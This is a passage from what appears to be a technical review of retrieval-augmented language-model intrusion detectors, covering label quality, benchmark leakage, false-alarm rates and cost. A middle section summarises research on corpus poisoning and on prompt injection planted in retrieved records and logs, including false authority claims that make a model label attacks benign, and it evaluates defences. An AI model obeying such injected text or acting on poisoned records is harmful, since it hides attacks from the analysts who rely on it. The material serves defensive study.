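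MalRAG reached an average recall of 99% on USTC-2016, one of its test collections. Huang and Yang found that 41% of flows in that collection have the same first 20 packets as a flow with a different label, once they remove identifying details such as addresses and ports. They calculate that no classifier limited to this input could exceed an average recall of 88%. MalRAG must therefore have used information that their input leaves out, or a different selection of flows. The extra information could be the gaps between packets, which may reflect the conditions of each recording as much as the malware.

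### Finding wrong labels and fixing them

Scattered errors are fairly easy to find. Flood and colleagues compare each record with its four nearest neighbours and flag it as suspect if most of them have a different label. An operator can run the same test on a corpus using the detector's existing distance measure. It takes seconds for a few thousand records.

The test wrongly flags rare but correctly labelled records, since a record from an attack class with only two examples can have at most one neighbour with its own label. It also misses a campaign whose records all carry the same wrong label, because those records are one another's neighbours.

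Random checks don't reliably find a mislabelled campaign. If it makes up 0.1% of the corpus, an analyst who checks 300 random records has a 74% chance of seeing none of it. Checking by group works better. For their manual review, Flood and colleagues grouped flows that had the same destination port and nearly the same byte counts in each direction, then examined one flow from each group in the recorded packets. This reduced tens of thousands of flows to a small number of groups. A campaign of near-identical flows becomes one or a few groups, so someone looks at it however small it is.

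This method requires the original packets, which many organisations don't keep. Without them, an operator can compare the labels with a source that didn't produce them, such as Suricata alerts or logs from the machines. The machine logs are stronger evidence because they can show which program opened a connection, but they require installing logging software on those machines.

The analysts will also make mistakes. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (2025) cautions that relabelling in practice can leave errors in place or add new ones.

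Cleaning can also leave few examples of some attacks. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) started from a corrected version of CICIDS2017 and removed exact duplicates and identical flows with conflicting labels. This left only 104 web-attack flows and 7,695 port-scan flows, compared with about 159,000 port-scan flows in the corrected version by Engelen and colleagues.

Removing duplicate records mostly helps retrieval. Five copies of one record count as five votes but provide only one piece of evidence, and if the label is wrong, all five votes are wrong. Removing copies also changes the class mix, so the corpus builder should store how many original records each remaining one represents.

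### Records that never crossed a network

The RAG-IDS data includes synthetic records, interpolated from real ones to enlarge the rare classes. This is a common way to balance a dataset, usually with a technique called SMOTE. About 84% of the 450,000 attack records in the balanced dataset are synthetic, so roughly 1,500 of the 1,800 attack records in the corpus are probably synthetic too. Apurba and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't examined how realistic the synthetic records are.

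Interpolation can produce flows that couldn't exist. For example, the midpoint between a flow of 10 packets averaging 100 bytes and one of 20 packets averaging 400 bytes is a flow of 15 packets averaging 250 bytes. Its total should be 3,750 bytes, but the interpolated total is 4,500.

SMOTE also adds little variety. For worms, Apurba and colleagues interpolated only between each flow and its single nearest neighbour, so almost 50,000 synthetic worms lie on at most 197 line segments. If one of the 197 original worms were mislabelled, about 250 synthetic records would start from it and carry the same wrong label. In CICIDS2017, Flood and colleagues found that 72.7% of the flows for the Heartbleed attack had exactly the same number of bytes from the attacker, and 71.4% did after SMOTE.

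If two real attack flows lie on either side of a region of ordinary traffic, the synthetic attack records generated between them fall inside that region. Harmless flows there then have neighbours labelled as attacks.

An operator can detect this by marking synthetic records and counting how often they are the nearest neighbour of a benign test flow. Removing them is often easy. RAG-IDS needed 200 records per class, and its training data had at least 300 real flows for every class except worms, which had 197, so a fully real corpus would have been three records short.

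### Borrowed and automatic labels

An organisation with few labelled attacks of its own may want to use another's corpus, but the two organisations may record the same traffic differently. Flow software splits long connections after a time limit, which Pekar and Jozsa changed from a default of 1,800 seconds to 120 to match CICIDS2017. A 30-minute connection is one record under the default limit and about 15 under the shorter one, and the records look very different.

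Mixing sources can create a worse error. Suppose all the attack records come from outside and all the benign ones from the organisation's own network. Any quirk of the local equipment then becomes a sign of harmless traffic, and the records most similar to a local attack may be the local benign ones. A test on flows from the same two sources would miss this error and give excellent scores.

To check for this, the operator can run a few harmless imitation attacks on the local network and see which records the search returns. Adding benign records from the outside source and labelled attacks from the local one makes the quirks less predictive of the label. Running the attacks takes a day or two of a security tester's time and may require permission to use attack tools on a working network.

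Some datasets get their labels from a program. *A Data-Centric Network Traffic Dataset for Anomaly Detection* (Garabato, 2026) starts with real firewall logs from an institution, which is a big advantage over simulated traffic. A clustering algorithm then groups similar flows, the groups become the labels, and SMOTE balances the classes.

When a corpus is labelled by clustering, nearby records tend to share a label, so the neighbours will usually agree and the detector will score well on held-out flows. Neither result shows that flows labelled "anomaly" are attacks. Garabato confirms that the classes separate well, but classes made by clustering would do so whatever they contained. To check the labels, an analyst would have to examine some flows from each cluster. Examining 30 flows from each of 20 clusters, at two minutes per flow, would take 20 hours.

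**The detector's own verdicts.** The cheapest labels of all are the ones the detector has just produced, and writing them back into the corpus would keep it current for free. The trouble is that each mistake then becomes evidence for the next one. Suppose a new attack flow has five neighbours, labelled, from nearest to farthest, benign, attack, benign, attack and benign. A majority vote says "benign", and the program stores the flow under that label. Here is what happens as near-copies of the flow keep arriving:

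| Copy | Neighbours that are earlier verdicts | Benign neighbours out of five |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 3 |
| 2nd | 1 | 3 |
| 3rd | 2 | 4 |
| 4th | 3 | 4 |
| 5th | 4 | 5 |

By the fifth copy, a three-to-two decision has become unanimous, although nobody has learned anything new about the traffic. A program that stores only its most confident verdicts would not have stored the first copy, but it would still store any confident mistake. An attacker could also exploit this loop.

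Every record should therefore include the source of its label, whether a person or a machine. The operator can then track what share of retrieved neighbours have machine-made labels, and whether agreement among neighbours is rising faster than the number of human-checked labels. The simplest remedy is to count only human-checked records in the vote. At a minute per flow, checking 200 new records a day takes over three hours, so it makes sense to focus on groups of similar flows and cases where the neighbours disagree, plus a few random unanimous verdicts.

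## Can an attacker plant records that make attacks look benign?

An attacker can plant records that make attacks look benign if they can get enough of them into the corpus. In the most direct published test, planting attack records falsely labeled "benign" cut a detector's macro F1 by more than a third.

Retrieval adds two weaknesses. The first is corpus poisoning, in which an attacker inserts misleading records into the collection that the detector searches. The effect is like that of a mislabelled campaign, except that the attacker chooses the errors. An attacker can also poison a conventional classifier's training data, but the false data has no effect until the next training run. A false record in a retrieval corpus can affect the next search, because the detector can use new records without retraining.

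The second is prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in retrieved data. This can happen because a language model receives the operator's instructions and the data as one piece of text. A vote among the neighbours is open to poisoning but not to injection, because it uses only labels and distances.

### Who can write to the corpus

Apurba and colleagues assume an attacker who can query the detector, see its answers and add some records. They consider corpora that take in outside threat feeds, collections that several security teams share, and automated enrichment, where programs add records or context from other services. An employee with legitimate access could also plant records.

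If a detector stores its own verdicts as new records, an attacker needs no access at all, only an attack that it wrongly passes.

### What PoisonedRAG showed

The best-known result comes from question answering. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who picks a question and a false answer, then plants texts that support the answer and are written so that the search will find them for that question. With five planted texts per question among 2.7 million genuine ones, the system gave the false answer 97% of the time on one dataset. The attacker could neither read the corpus nor query the language model. The search returned five texts, so most of what the model read was false. The attack succeeded less often when the search returned more texts than the attacker had planted.

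*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) points out that PoisonedRAG needs its planted texts to outnumber the correct ones among those retrieved, and presents an attack designed to avoid this requirement. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 attacks. In its version of the test, PoisonedRAG succeeded on 62% of questions, but on only 11% after the researchers added many more correct texts close to each question. The success rate of an attack that relies on a single planted text fell less, from 88% to 50%.

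Knowing the target's embedding model also helps an attacker. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) includes a small test on 156,777 documents from a network security vendor. The search never returned texts written for general security collections, but texts written with the vendor's own embedding model ranked first or second in all three scenarios. Several of the traffic detectors use public embedding models, which attackers can use too.

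Some of this should carry over to network traffic. The attacker knows the "question" in advance because it is their own future traffic. But a flow record contains only numbers and a label, with no text that could persuade the model of a false answer, so its influence depends on how close it lies to the new flow and how many neighbours have a different label. Attack types with hundreds of genuine records should therefore be harder to hide than rare ones.

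### Planted records in a traffic detector

To poison RAG-IDS, Apurba and colleagues took descriptions of attack flows, changed their labels to "benign" and added them to the 2,000-record corpus with their original embeddings. The search therefore still found them for attack traffic. They reused the 499 test flows from their comparison with tree classifiers and averaged three runs. These are the macro F1 scores:

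| Planted records, relative to the corpus | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.270 | 0.274 |
| 1% | 0.265 | 0.270 |
| 5% | 0.242 | 0.241 |
| 10% | 0.225 | 0.216 |
| 20% | 0.201 | 0.186 |
| 30% | 0.167 | 0.154 |

A 30% share is 600 planted records, three times the number of genuine benign ones. Apurba and colleagues treat that as a stress test and consider 1% to 5% closer to what a partly compromised feed would contain. At 1%, the score fell by 0.005, less than the variation between runs.

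They also tried planting only one or two records. With five neighbours per flow, the score stayed at 0.2611, which they attribute to the clean neighbours outweighing a single false one.

This result is only partly reassuring because macro F1 measures damage to the whole detector, while an attacker may want to hide just one campaign. One or two records placed at random among nine attack types may never come near most of the test flows. But if three of the five records nearest to the campaign's traffic were planted with false labels, they would win a majority vote, and three records are 0.15% of this corpus. Apurba and colleagues didn't test a campaign-specific attack. They also don't report how many attack flows were misclassified as benign, which is the figure an operator would want most.

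A planted record has more influence in a small corpus. In *Knowledge Base Poisoning Attacks and Defense for Policy-Aware LLM-RAG Framework* (2026), a study of military mission planning, one planted rule made up 1.6% of the rule collection and corrupted 85% of the contexts the model received. Detectors that retrieve rules instead of flows may face the same risk, since a single rule can apply to much of the traffic. MA-IDS may be especially exposed because it retrieves only one rule per flow, so nothing in the prompt can contradict a false one.

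### Does the defence work?

The main part of the RAG-IDS defence checks each record's label against its embedding. For each class, the program computes a centroid, the average of the embeddings of that class's records. If a record labelled "benign" lies closer to the centroid for another class, the label is suspect, and the program gives it a penalty:

penalty = (distance to its own label's centroid − distance to the nearest centroid) / distance to its own label's centroid

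Suppose a record labeled benign is 0.50 from the benign centroid and 0.30 from the port-scan centroid. Its penalty is (0.50 − 0.30) / 0.50 = 0.40. The program subtracts 0.3 times the penalty from the record's search score and sorts the records again. A suspect record moves down the list but stays in the corpus.

The method suits this attack because a relabelled attack record keeps its attack-like embedding. Apurba and colleagues report that the defence "recovers" between 100% of performance at 1% poisoning and 57% at 30%. But they calculate recovery by dividing the defended system's score by the score on a clean corpus. By that measure, the undefended system recovers 62% at 30% poisoning (0.167 out of 0.270). The defended system scores 0.005 higher than the undefended one at 1% poisoning, which is within the variation between runs. The two are level at 5%, and the defended system scores lower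 at every higher rate.

Apurba and colleagues acknowledge that scores can be lower with the defence than without it, and suggest that moving suspect records down the list may displace useful ones. When they turned on each part of the defence separately, the label check alone produced nearly the whole effect. At 30% poisoning in that test, it lowered macro F1 from 0.170 to 0.153. The evidence so far suggests it does slightly more harm than good.

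A likely reason is that the check needs classes whose embeddings are well separated. In RAG-IDS, most retrieved records have the wrong label even when nobody has tampered with the corpus, so a genuine attack record may easily be closer to another class's centroid than to its own. In the military study, where the rules fall into three categories, a related check kept planted rules out of every context and raised no false alarms.

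The test also favours the defence in two ways. First, the program computed the centroids before the planted records arrived. If it had computed them afterwards, at 30% poisoning three quarters of the records labelled "benign" would have been attacks with changed labels. The benign centroid would have moved towards these attacks, making their labels look more consistent. Second, the test didn't include attackers who know about the check and choose records already near the benign centroid. Apurba and colleagues name both as limitations.

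Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, reviewed 118 studies of defences against leaks and poisoning in retrieval systems. The proposed defence improved protection in 108 of them, but nearly all the researchers were testing their own defence. When attackers adapted to it, one kind of document detector missed up to about 96% of planted documents.

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, recommend running the same poisoned queries with and without the defence, a comparison that "recovery" leaves out. In one of their tests, a defence called TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 of 100 replies and introduced it in 20 others, leaving the total at 60. But in 14 of the 20 new cases, the model had mentioned the false answer only to question or reject it. When a second model judged which replies endorsed the false answer, TrustRAG reduced the total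 from 35 to 11. This scoring problem doesn't arise for RAG-IDS, since its output is a single label.

### Text that the model obeys

Apurba and colleagues also appended five kinds of instruction to a retrieved record, each meant to make the model answer "benign". When the tampered record was one of five retrieved neighbours, the instructions flipped between 0.6% and 2.4% of labels. When it was the only record retrieved, they flipped 35% to 55%.

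The defence scores each record for suspicious phrases and moves suspect ones down the list. With one record, it has no effect because there is nothing to reorder. With five records, it lowered macro F1 further for three of the five instructions, in one case from 0.240 to 0.161. Apurba and colleagues attribute this to the reordering of the legitimate records. The tampered record may also have more influence at the end of the list, next to the flow being classified, because language models often give the last example extra weight. Deleting the record instead of moving it would avoid this.

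The test of the phrase filter was also easy, because the filter's example sentences paraphrase the five instructions. Even so, in an early pilot with 30 attack records, the filter neutralised only 63% of the instructions worded as an ordinary note, compared with at least 93% of the more explicit ones.

A flow record made only of numbers can't contain written instructions to the model. A program can enforce this by rejecting any record whose numerical fields contain anything but numbers, or whose label isn't on a fixed list. This check takes almost no effort and should stop prompt injection through the flow records themselves, but it won't catch false labels.

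Detectors that read logs or web requests can't apply such a strict rule, because outsiders write part of the text. Logs record requested web addresses and attempted usernames exactly as typed. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) tested attacks that hide text in the log being judged, so the attacker didn't need access to any corpus. The tests used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini and synthetic logs, 120 of them malicious in each test.

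When the model had to label each log, direct orders to ignore earlier instructions never worked, but false claims of authority made it label 68% of the malicious logs benign. Marking each field as untrusted data reduced this to 15%. When the answer was also restricted to a few fixed labels, the rate was 33%, since that limits only what the model can write. Averaged over all the tests, which also covered summaries and recommended responses, attacks succeeded 26.6% of the time with no defence and 11.8% with the strongest one. These results come from one older model, and direct orders had worked well in earlier studies, so the rates probably date quickly.

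Summaries were the most vulnerable to attack. Even direct instructions worked there in up to 15% of cases. With no defence, text that imitated the log's own formatting succeeded in 96% of cases, usually by getting the model to leave out the attack or play it down. If a vote decided the verdict and the model only wrote the explanation, the label would stay correct, but the explanation could still mislead an analyst.

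Altered reference material can have a similar effect. Ikbarieh, Aryal and Gupta (2025), in *RAG-targeted Adversarial Attack on LLM-based Threat Detection and Mitigation Framework*, replaced words in a corpus of attack descriptions while roughly preserving their meaning. ChatGPT-5 Thinking then linked the traffic to the attack less clearly, and its advice was less practical. A random forest classified the traffic without using the corpus, so the altered descriptions could not change its verdicts.

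A model that treats every record strictly as data will still accept a false label, because the label is data. Warning the model about bad evidence is a separate defense. In Dahal and Xiong's question-answering tests, an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence raised the number of replies that endorsed the planted answer from 35 to 61 out of 100.

### Several independent neighbours

The gap between one record and five in the injection test is the best evidence in traffic research for using several neighbours, but they protect the model only if most of them are genuine. According to *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025), RobustRAG, which has the model answer from each retrieved text separately and then combines the answers, fails once more than half of the texts are planted. Detection can fail in the same way. One detector that Dahal and Xiong tested caught 59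 of 60 successful attacks when one retrieved passage was false, but none when all five were, presumably because there was no accurate passage left to compare them with.

Weighting votes by distance also weakens the protection, because one planted record that nearly matches the new flow can outweigh all the genuine ones. An operator could cap the weight of any one record or allow each source a single vote. Suppose the five neighbours are three "benign" records from one outside feed, an attack record from a second feed and an attack record from the local network. A plain vote labels the flow benign by three to two, but allowing one vote per source changes the label to attack by two to one. Nobody seems to have tested this on traffic, and it fails if the attacker controls several sources.

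### Checking where records come from

A system can count sources only if the corpus stores them. A provenance record shows where each entry came from, who or what labelled it, and when. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that current vector databases often store little of this information. The FBI's *AI Data Security*, guidance published jointly with other security agencies, recommends tracking provenance and using digital signatures, which show that a record came from a particular source and hasn't been changed since. Alston & Bird (2025), a law firm summarising the guidance, lists the same checks for third-party data, which would include shared threat feeds.

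The evidence for these measures is better than for filters that judge content, but it comes from tests on documents, not traffic. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested several layers of defence on building regulations. The most effective layer excluded every document whose digital fingerprint was not on an approved list. It blocked the planted documents, but some false content still got through in descriptions that the system had extracted from them earlier. A detector that turns flows into rules has the same problem, since deleting a bad flow doesn't delete a rule that a model wrote from it.

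An approved list can't distinguish a poisoned new record from a genuine one, and new records are the main reason for using retrieval. Signatures don't protect against a trusted source that turns malicious. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) cites a test in which an insider with valid signing credentials was as successful as an attacker facing no defence.

Someone still has to check new records, and it makes sense to start with those labelled "benign", because a false "benign" label hides an attack, while a false "attack" label causes false alarms that analysts will probably notice. An organisation can usually collect harmless traffic from its own network, so it could accept attack records from outside feeds quickly and hold benign ones until a person has reviewed them. The drawback is that outside benign records make quirks of the local equipment less misleading, though a few reviewed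 ones may be enough.

Restricting who can write to the corpus is the easiest safeguard, and ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* (2025) lists access controls among the joint guidance's ten practices. The program that classifies traffic needs only read access. For read permissions, Liu and colleagues found that checks inside the database worked much better than filtering the results after a search. The same probably applies to writing, so holding a doubtful record outside the index is safer than relying on a filter to demote it later.

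### Tracing a bad verdict to its source

When prevention fails, an operator needs to find the records responsible. *Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents RAGForensics, a system for doing this. When a user reports a wrong answer, the system retrieves the texts for that question again and uses a language model to judge whether each one pushes towards the wrong answer. It removes those that do and repeats the search until enough harmless texts remain. On three question-answering datasets, it correctly classified 97% to 99% of texts as planted or genuine.

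*Who Taught the Lie?* reports that RAGForensics fails when an attacker disguises the link between the planted text and the answer. Its own method, RAGOrigin, also considers how highly the search ranks each text and how much that text alone changes the model's output. RAGOrigin remained effective in tests with 15 attacks. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) tries to locate the exact characters responsible for an attack, which would suit log entries more than rows of numbers.

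These methods would need changes to work on traffic. Every neighbour labelled "benign" pushes the answer towards "benign", whether the record is planted or genuine, so the test RAGForensics uses can't separate the two. When the detector decides by a vote, the influential records are trivial to find, because the neighbours and their weights fully determine the result. Deciding which records are false is harder, and for that the operator needs their provenance and, ideally, the original packets.

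Tracing also depends on someone noticing the error. Chatbot users may complain about a bad answer, but an attack that the detector passed as harmless may go unnoticed for weeks, until another tool or a stolen file reveals it. By then the corpus will have changed, so repeating the search may return different neighbours. The detector should therefore save the identifiers of the retrieved records with every verdict, along with a copy of any record the operator later deletes. Five eight-byte identifiers take 40 bytes per flow, or about 40 megabytes a day for a million flows. An analyst who finds one planted record can then look up every other record from the same source and every past verdict that relied on any of them.

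## Do benchmark results carry over to a live network?

Benchmark scores probably overstate how well these detectors would work on a live network. In many tests the corpus contains near-copies of the test flows, which makes retrieval easier than it would be with new traffic. Most tests also contain a far larger share of attacks than ordinary traffic does, which hides how many false alarms an operator would get. A model that writes text about every flow also can't keep up with a busy network on one graphics card.

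### Near-copies in the corpus

An attack program often opens many connections that look almost the same. Suppose one attack produced *m* such flows, and a researcher shuffles the dataset and puts 80% of it in the corpus. The chance that a given test flow from this attack has at least one sibling in the corpus is about:

1 − 0.2^(m − 1)

That is 80% for an attack with two flows, 96% with three and 99.8% with five. Most attacks in these datasets have hundreds.

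Researchers call this data leakage because information about the test answers gets into the material the detector learns from. Leakage also raises the scores of conventional classifiers. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) lists an earlier study in which a decision tree reached 100% accuracy on a random split. Retrieval is especially exposed because it looks for the closest stored record and copies that record's label into the prompt. If the record is a near-copy of the test flow, the copied label is effectively the answer.

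*When Simple Model Just Works* (2025) found that a simple baseline, which classifies a flow by its distance to stored flows, scored better on network traffic datasets with a larger share of duplicate flows. The paper's explanation is that encrypted connections, seen only as sequences of packet metadata, are fairly deterministic, so a program that repeats an exchange produces the same sequence. Duplicates also appear in data from working networks, and identical flows sometimes belong to different classes.

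Near-copies in a dataset partly reflect real traffic. A program that checks for updates every hour will look the same tomorrow, so a detector may fairly use yesterday's record of it. *Data Curation and Quality Assurance for Machine Learning-based Cyber Intrusion Detection* (2021) reports earlier findings of many redundant records in CICIDS2017. It argues that repeated training records can simply reflect how common an attack is, and that the danger is a large overlap between training and test data.

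A retrieved copy of a flow helps on a live network only if the operator would have had it, correctly labelled, when the flow arrived. Operators often have such copies for routine benign traffic, but not for a new attack, because when the attack's 801st flow arrives, nobody has labelled the first 800.

### Splitting by session, by campaign and by date

Luo and colleagues took more care over this than most. They split MalRAG's data by session, which keeps all the packets of one connection on the same side of the split. They also randomised addresses, ports, TCP sequence numbers (which count the bytes in a connection) and the server name that a computer sends at the start of many encrypted connections. Otherwise the search could have matched two flows just because both contacted the same server.

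These steps remove identifiers but not closely related sessions. Two connections that one infected machine opened a minute apart count as different sessions, so a random split can put one in the corpus and the other in the test set. Luo and colleagues also kept the mix of classes and protocols the same on both sides of the split. Repeating the split with five random seeds averages out chance variation but doesn't remove the leakage, because every random split leaks in the same way.

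Campos tested a stricter method, which trains the classifier on all attack campaigns but one and tests it on the one left out. Most datasets don't mark campaigns, so Campos often used days as the boundary between them. The tests used conventional models, mainly random forests and XGBoost, on four popular datasets.

Scores were substantially lower than with ordinary random splits. Classifiers that only separated attacks from benign traffic often kept acceptable overall scores, but those that classified attacks by type often missed the rarer ones. Models trained on one dataset also performed poorly on closely related datasets.

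Besides leakage, unfamiliar attack tools could also explain the drop. On some held-out days the attackers used tools that appear nowhere in the training data, so those tests also measure how well a classifier copes with a new tool. Campos regards testing on held-out days as a conservative way to check whether a model has learned the category of attack. Attacks that took place on only one day can't be tested this way, so Campos merged them with similar attacks or left them out.

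Nobody seems to have run this test on a retrieval-based detector that uses a language model, and it would be difficult for some of them. Campos had to exclude a family of standardised datasets because it merges all flows into one file without time boundaries. That family includes NF-BoT-IoT and NF-ToN-IoT, which Islam and colleagues used to test MA-IDS and Islam and Dina used to test SERA-IDS. Repeating those tests by campaign would require the original recordings.

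A time-ordered split, in which the corpus ends on some date and the test uses only later traffic, is simpler than holding out one campaign. It also matches an operator's position more closely, because ordinary traffic changes along with the attacks. Apurba and colleagues drew their corpus and test flows from one dataset and warn against extending their results to traffic that has changed.

In a time-ordered test, a campaign that runs past the cut-off date still has flows on both sides. To keep the test realistic, the researcher should leave a gap between the two sides as long as an analyst would need to label the earlier flows. The researcher should also try more than one cut-off date, because in Bui and colleagues' firewall data, moving the date by six days made a drop of 0.20 disappear.

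Researchers can check for leakage in minutes, without running a language model, by scoring a nearest-neighbour vote on a random split and again on a split by campaign or date. If the vote's score drops sharply on the second split, the full detector's score probably will too, since the language model is given the same neighbours.

### Addresses, ports and other shortcuts

A detector can also score well by learning details of the recorded traffic that have nothing to do with attacks. Mehavilla, Rodríguez and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating large language models effectiveness for flow-based intrusion detection*, reviewed nine earlier studies of language models as intrusion detectors. Six gave the model features that make this possible, such as addresses, ports or timestamps, two didn't make their features clear, and only one avoided the problem. The six include the 2024 experiment in which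 GPT-4 exceeded 95% accuracy with ten examples in the prompt. GPT-4 had chosen the most important features itself, and they included IP addresses.

Ports are harder to judge than addresses. An attack on a web server has to use a web port, so the port is legitimate evidence. But if a dataset contains little benign traffic on that port, a detector can learn to flag everything on it, which would cause a very large number of false alarms on a network with a busy web server.

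### Most alerts would be false

Suppose a network carries one million flows a day, of which 0.1% are attacks. A detector finds 95% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the benign flows:

- Attacks: 1,000, of which it flags 950.
- Benign flows: 999,000, of which it flags 9,990.

Of the 10,940 alerts, 950 (8.7%) are real. At five minutes per alert, an analyst would need 912 hours, or 114 eight-hour shifts, to check a day's alerts.

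Most of the false alerts come from the sheer number of benign flows. Catching every attack would raise the share of real alerts only to 9.1%, while lowering the false-positive rate has a large effect:

| False-positive rate | False alerts per day | Share of alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% |

People tend to overlook base rates, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy. Apurba and colleagues cite Stefan Axelsson's version of the argument as a reason not to use their system as the only detector.

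A detector with a high benchmark score can still raise thousands of false alerts a day. In a test by Mehavilla and colleagues, XGBoost and a fine-tuned language model had F1 scores of 0.967 and 0.965 at telling attacks from benign traffic. XGBoost wrongly flagged about 1.7% of benign flows and the language model 2.6%. On the network above, those rates would mean about 17,000 and 26,000 false alerts a day, a difference of 9,000 between two models whose F1 scores differ by only 0.002.

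A system that raises no false alarms in a small test may still raise many on a live network. ReGAIN, the system by Shajarian and colleagues, raised none on 609 benign connections in a test on SYN floods, which swamp a server with requests to open connections. With a sample of that size, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as about 0.5%, or about 5,000 false alerts a day on a network with a million benign connections a day.

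In that test, Shajarian and colleagues labeled a connection as an attack if the request got no reply, so a one-line program that reads the connection's state could get a perfect score. When human experts labeled the traffic instead, ReGAIN wrongly flagged 114 of 701 benign connections (16%). About 87% of the connections in the original test were attacks, compared with one in a thousand flows in the example network.

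To show that a false-positive rate is below 0.01%, a researcher needs about 30,000 benign flows with no false alarms. Apurba and colleagues' balanced test included only about 50 benign flows per run, too few to rule out a rate of 5% even if the system had raised no false alarms.

Counting individual flows exaggerates analysts' workload. One new backup program may cause thousands of false alerts, and an analyst who recognises it can dismiss them together. Attack flows also come in groups, and catching one flow of a long campaign is enough. The number of alerts per day after grouping would be more useful, but none of these studies report it.

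### What a verdict costs in time and money

At 1.9 seconds per flow, RAG-IDS would need about 22 graphics cards running nonstop to classify a million flows a day. Traffic isn't spread evenly, though, and if a tenth of it arrives in the busiest hour, keeping up would take 53 cards.

An attacker could make this much worse by scanning all 65,535 TCP ports of a single machine, which creates about that many flows and would keep one card busy for 35 hours. A detector that processes flows in order would not reach an attack launched right after the scan until those 35 hours had passed.

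The time per flow depends heavily on the kind of model:

| Detector | Time per flow | Flows per day, one at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, five fixed examples | 2.4 s | 36,000 |
| RAG-IDS (Mistral 7B), five retrieved records | 1.9 s | 45,000 |
| Jev, five fixed examples | 0.32 s | 270,000 |
| LLaMA 3.2 1B, fine-tuned | 0.01 s | 9 million |
| XGBoost | 0.000002 s | over 30 billion |

The rows come from different hardware, and the times for Gemini and Jev include the trip to a company's servers, so only the large differences are meaningful. An operator can also increase throughput by sending several requests at once or processing many prompts together on a newer card. The few-shot study with the perfect score falls in the same range as the prompted models, with times for 50 samples that average 0.47 seconds per flow for Gemma and 1.33 for Mistral. Rehman and colleagues processed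 between a few hundred and a few thousand flows an hour with small models, on the same type of card as RAG-IDS.

Jev is faster because it doesn't write text. In a pilot by Severo and colleagues, it was 4.8 times faster and 3.8 times cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In their main experiment, with one example per category, it was 7.7 times faster and 22 times cheaper than Gemini. At list prices, a million verdicts cost $74 with Jev and $1,651 with Gemini. For a network with a million flows a day, that comes to about $27,000 a year with Jev and $600,000 with Gemini. Longer prompts cost more, and with 40 examples the prices per million rise to $295 and $3,035 respectively.

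The LLaMA row shows that a language model can be fast enough. Mehavilla and colleagues fine-tuned three small language models on connection logs from Zeek, a traffic monitor, and compared them with conventional classifiers. The task was to separate benign traffic from distributed denial of service, scanning and Mirai, malware that infects devices such as cameras. With 50,000 training flows per class, XGBoost had an F1 of 0.970 and the best language model 0.962.

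The language models processed between 104 and 517 flows per second on a modest graphics card, so the slowest would take just under three hours to process a million flows. XGBoost processed more than 400,000 per second on the same task without a graphics card, and a simple decision tree reached 6.25 million per second on the two-class version of the task. The comparison used one dataset, one run per model, and test flows from the same recordings as the training flows.

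But a fine-tuned model is harder to update than a retrieval system. An operator who wants both speed and easy updates would do better with a vote over the retrieved labels.

A two-second delay matters less than the limit on volume, because a detector that reads finished flow records can't block a short connection. A flow record is normally complete only when the connection ends or reaches a time limit. Severo and colleagues therefore suggest running Jev beside the existing monitoring system, on copies of the flow records.

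### A fast classifier first

Nearly everyone who has measured these speeds suggests screening all the traffic with a conventional classifier and sending only flagged or ambiguous flows to the language model. Apurba, Mehavilla, Rehman, Severo and their colleagues all recommend some version of this, but none of them tested it. Luo and colleagues designed MalRAG to run as the second stage, but they tested it on public datasets, without an IDS in front of it passing on false alarms.

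Running RAG-IDS only on the example detector's alerts would save computing. It could process all 10,940 in just under six hours on one card.

Whether the verdicts improve is another matter. Suppose the second model keeps 90% of the real alerts and dismisses 80% of the false ones:

| | Real alerts | False alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the fast classifier | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| After the second model | 855 | 1,998 | 30% |

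That would be a big improvement for the analysts, but the system would miss 95 more attacks. For half the remaining alerts to be real, the second model would have to dismiss 91% of the false alerts while keeping 90% of the real ones.

These percentages are invented, and benchmark results can't provide real ones, because the benign flows that reach the second model already looked like attacks to a classifier. They are therefore harder to classify than a random sample of benign traffic. If both models read the same summary statistics, they may well make the same mistakes. In Apurba and colleagues' test on identical flows, RAG-IDS scored far below XGBoost, so letting it overrule XGBoost on the same data would probably make the verdicts worse.

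The second model has a better chance if it gets information that the first one lacks, such as packet contents, logs from the machine involved, or the history of the two addresses. Retrieving past alerts would also help. If analysts have closed 40 similar alerts as harmless, the 41st is probably harmless too, and a search can easily find those earlier alerts.

If the language model sees only the flows that the fast classifier flagged, it can remove alerts but not add any. If the classifier also passes on benign-looking flows it was unsure about, the language model can recover some missed attacks, but it has more flows to process.

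Using a fast classifier to decide which flows are searched weakens the case for retrieval on new attacks. An operator may add examples of a new attack to the corpus within the hour, but if the classifier labels the attack benign with high confidence, the search never runs. One remedy is to run the search, which is fast, on every flow and generate text only for alerts.

To test this, a researcher would run the fast classifier on real traffic, have people label everything it flagged and a sample of what it passed, and measure the second model on the labeled traffic.

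### Are the explanations any good?

If a fast classifier makes the decisions, the language model's remaining job is to explain them. The most careful test of that is by Houssel, Layeghy and colleagues (2025), in *eX-NIDS*. They took 50 malicious flows, told GPT-4 or Llama 3 that a detector had flagged each one, and asked why. In the enriched version, the prompt also contained definitions of the fields, protocol names, the reputation and location of the addresses, and earlier connections between them. Two experts then checked every explanation by hand:

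| | Every argument correct | Field values used correctly | No invented facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, flow only | 26% | 84% | 42% |
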